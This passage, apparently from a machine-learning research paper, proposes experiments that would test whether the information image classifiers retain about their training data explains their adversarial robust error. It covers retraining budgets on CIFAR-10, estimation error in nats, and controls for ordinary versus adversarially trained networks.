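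None of these studies compares an estimate of I(W;S) or CMI with robust error across many networks. Such an experiment could extend the method Harutyunyan and colleagues used to estimate f-CMI, in which they retrained a network on the same pairs of images with new coin tosses. Researchers would do this for every training method and record whether each network classified both images in a pair correctly, with and without an attack.

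Measuring how much these results depend on the coin tosses gives two estimates of information, one for ordinary errors and one for adversarial errors. Both are needed because some dependence affects only robustness.

The test would take a lot of computation but would be manageable. A hundred training methods with 64 networks each would take 6,400 training runs, about five times the 1,250 that Werpachowski and colleagues used for a single design. With 64 networks per method, chance alone could add up to about 0.016 nats per pair to a simple estimate. This exceeds the 0.011 nats (0.016 bits) implied by the membership attack on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so the researchers would have to correct for this error or train more networks.

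A direct test should change dependence by several methods, such as using more data, adding wrong labels, stopping training earlier or adding noise to the gradients, because each method also changes something else about the network. If robust error had the same relationship to the estimated mutual information under every method, dependence would be a more plausible cause of the error.

The link between dependence and robustness needs to be tested separately in ordinary and adversarially trained networks, because combining them would give a misleading result. In the CIFAR-10 figures of Song and colleagues, for example, the ordinary network had the lowest membership advantage but a robust error of 100%, because it had no defence. Ordinary networks also need to be tested with perturbations much smaller than 8/255, because at that size their error is always 100% and cannot vary with dependence.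 The attacks must also be strong, or networks that merely make adversarial examples harder to find will appear robust.

For adversarially trained networks, the main question is whether reducing the information also reduces the robust error on new images, as it should if the vulnerability claim is correct. The robust error on training images could instead rise to the same level, which would close the gap between the two errors without making the network harder to fool. Ordinary networks have almost no such gap, so lower information could help them only by making training and new images harder to attack at the same time, for example by preventing the network from memorizing wrong labels.
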